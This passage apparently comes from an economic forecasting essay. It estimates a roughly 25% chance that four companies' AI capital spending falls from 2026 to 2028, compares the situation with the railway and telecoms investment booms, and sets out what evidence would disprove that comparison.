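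A reasonable estimate is about a 25% chance that the four companies spend less in 2028 than in 2026, with a range of 15% to 40%. This estimate assumes that both classes deserve equal weight, that none of the four companies splits up or merges, and that they don't shift much of their construction to partners whose spending isn't counted. Someone who trusted only the infrastructure booms would use the top half of the range.

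People could keep using AI even if investment in it fell. British railways carried more passengers after 1847, and internet traffic kept growing after 2000, even though investment in both industries was shrinking.

The companies will report their 2028 spending in early 2029, but one result can't prove a 25% forecast right or wrong. The shared cause is easier to test. The comparison with railways and telecoms would fail if income from AI fell far short of the cost of the data centres through 2027 and the four companies still raised their spending in 2028. It would also fail if spending fell while data centres were full and profitable, for example because better software let companies do the same work with fewer chips.
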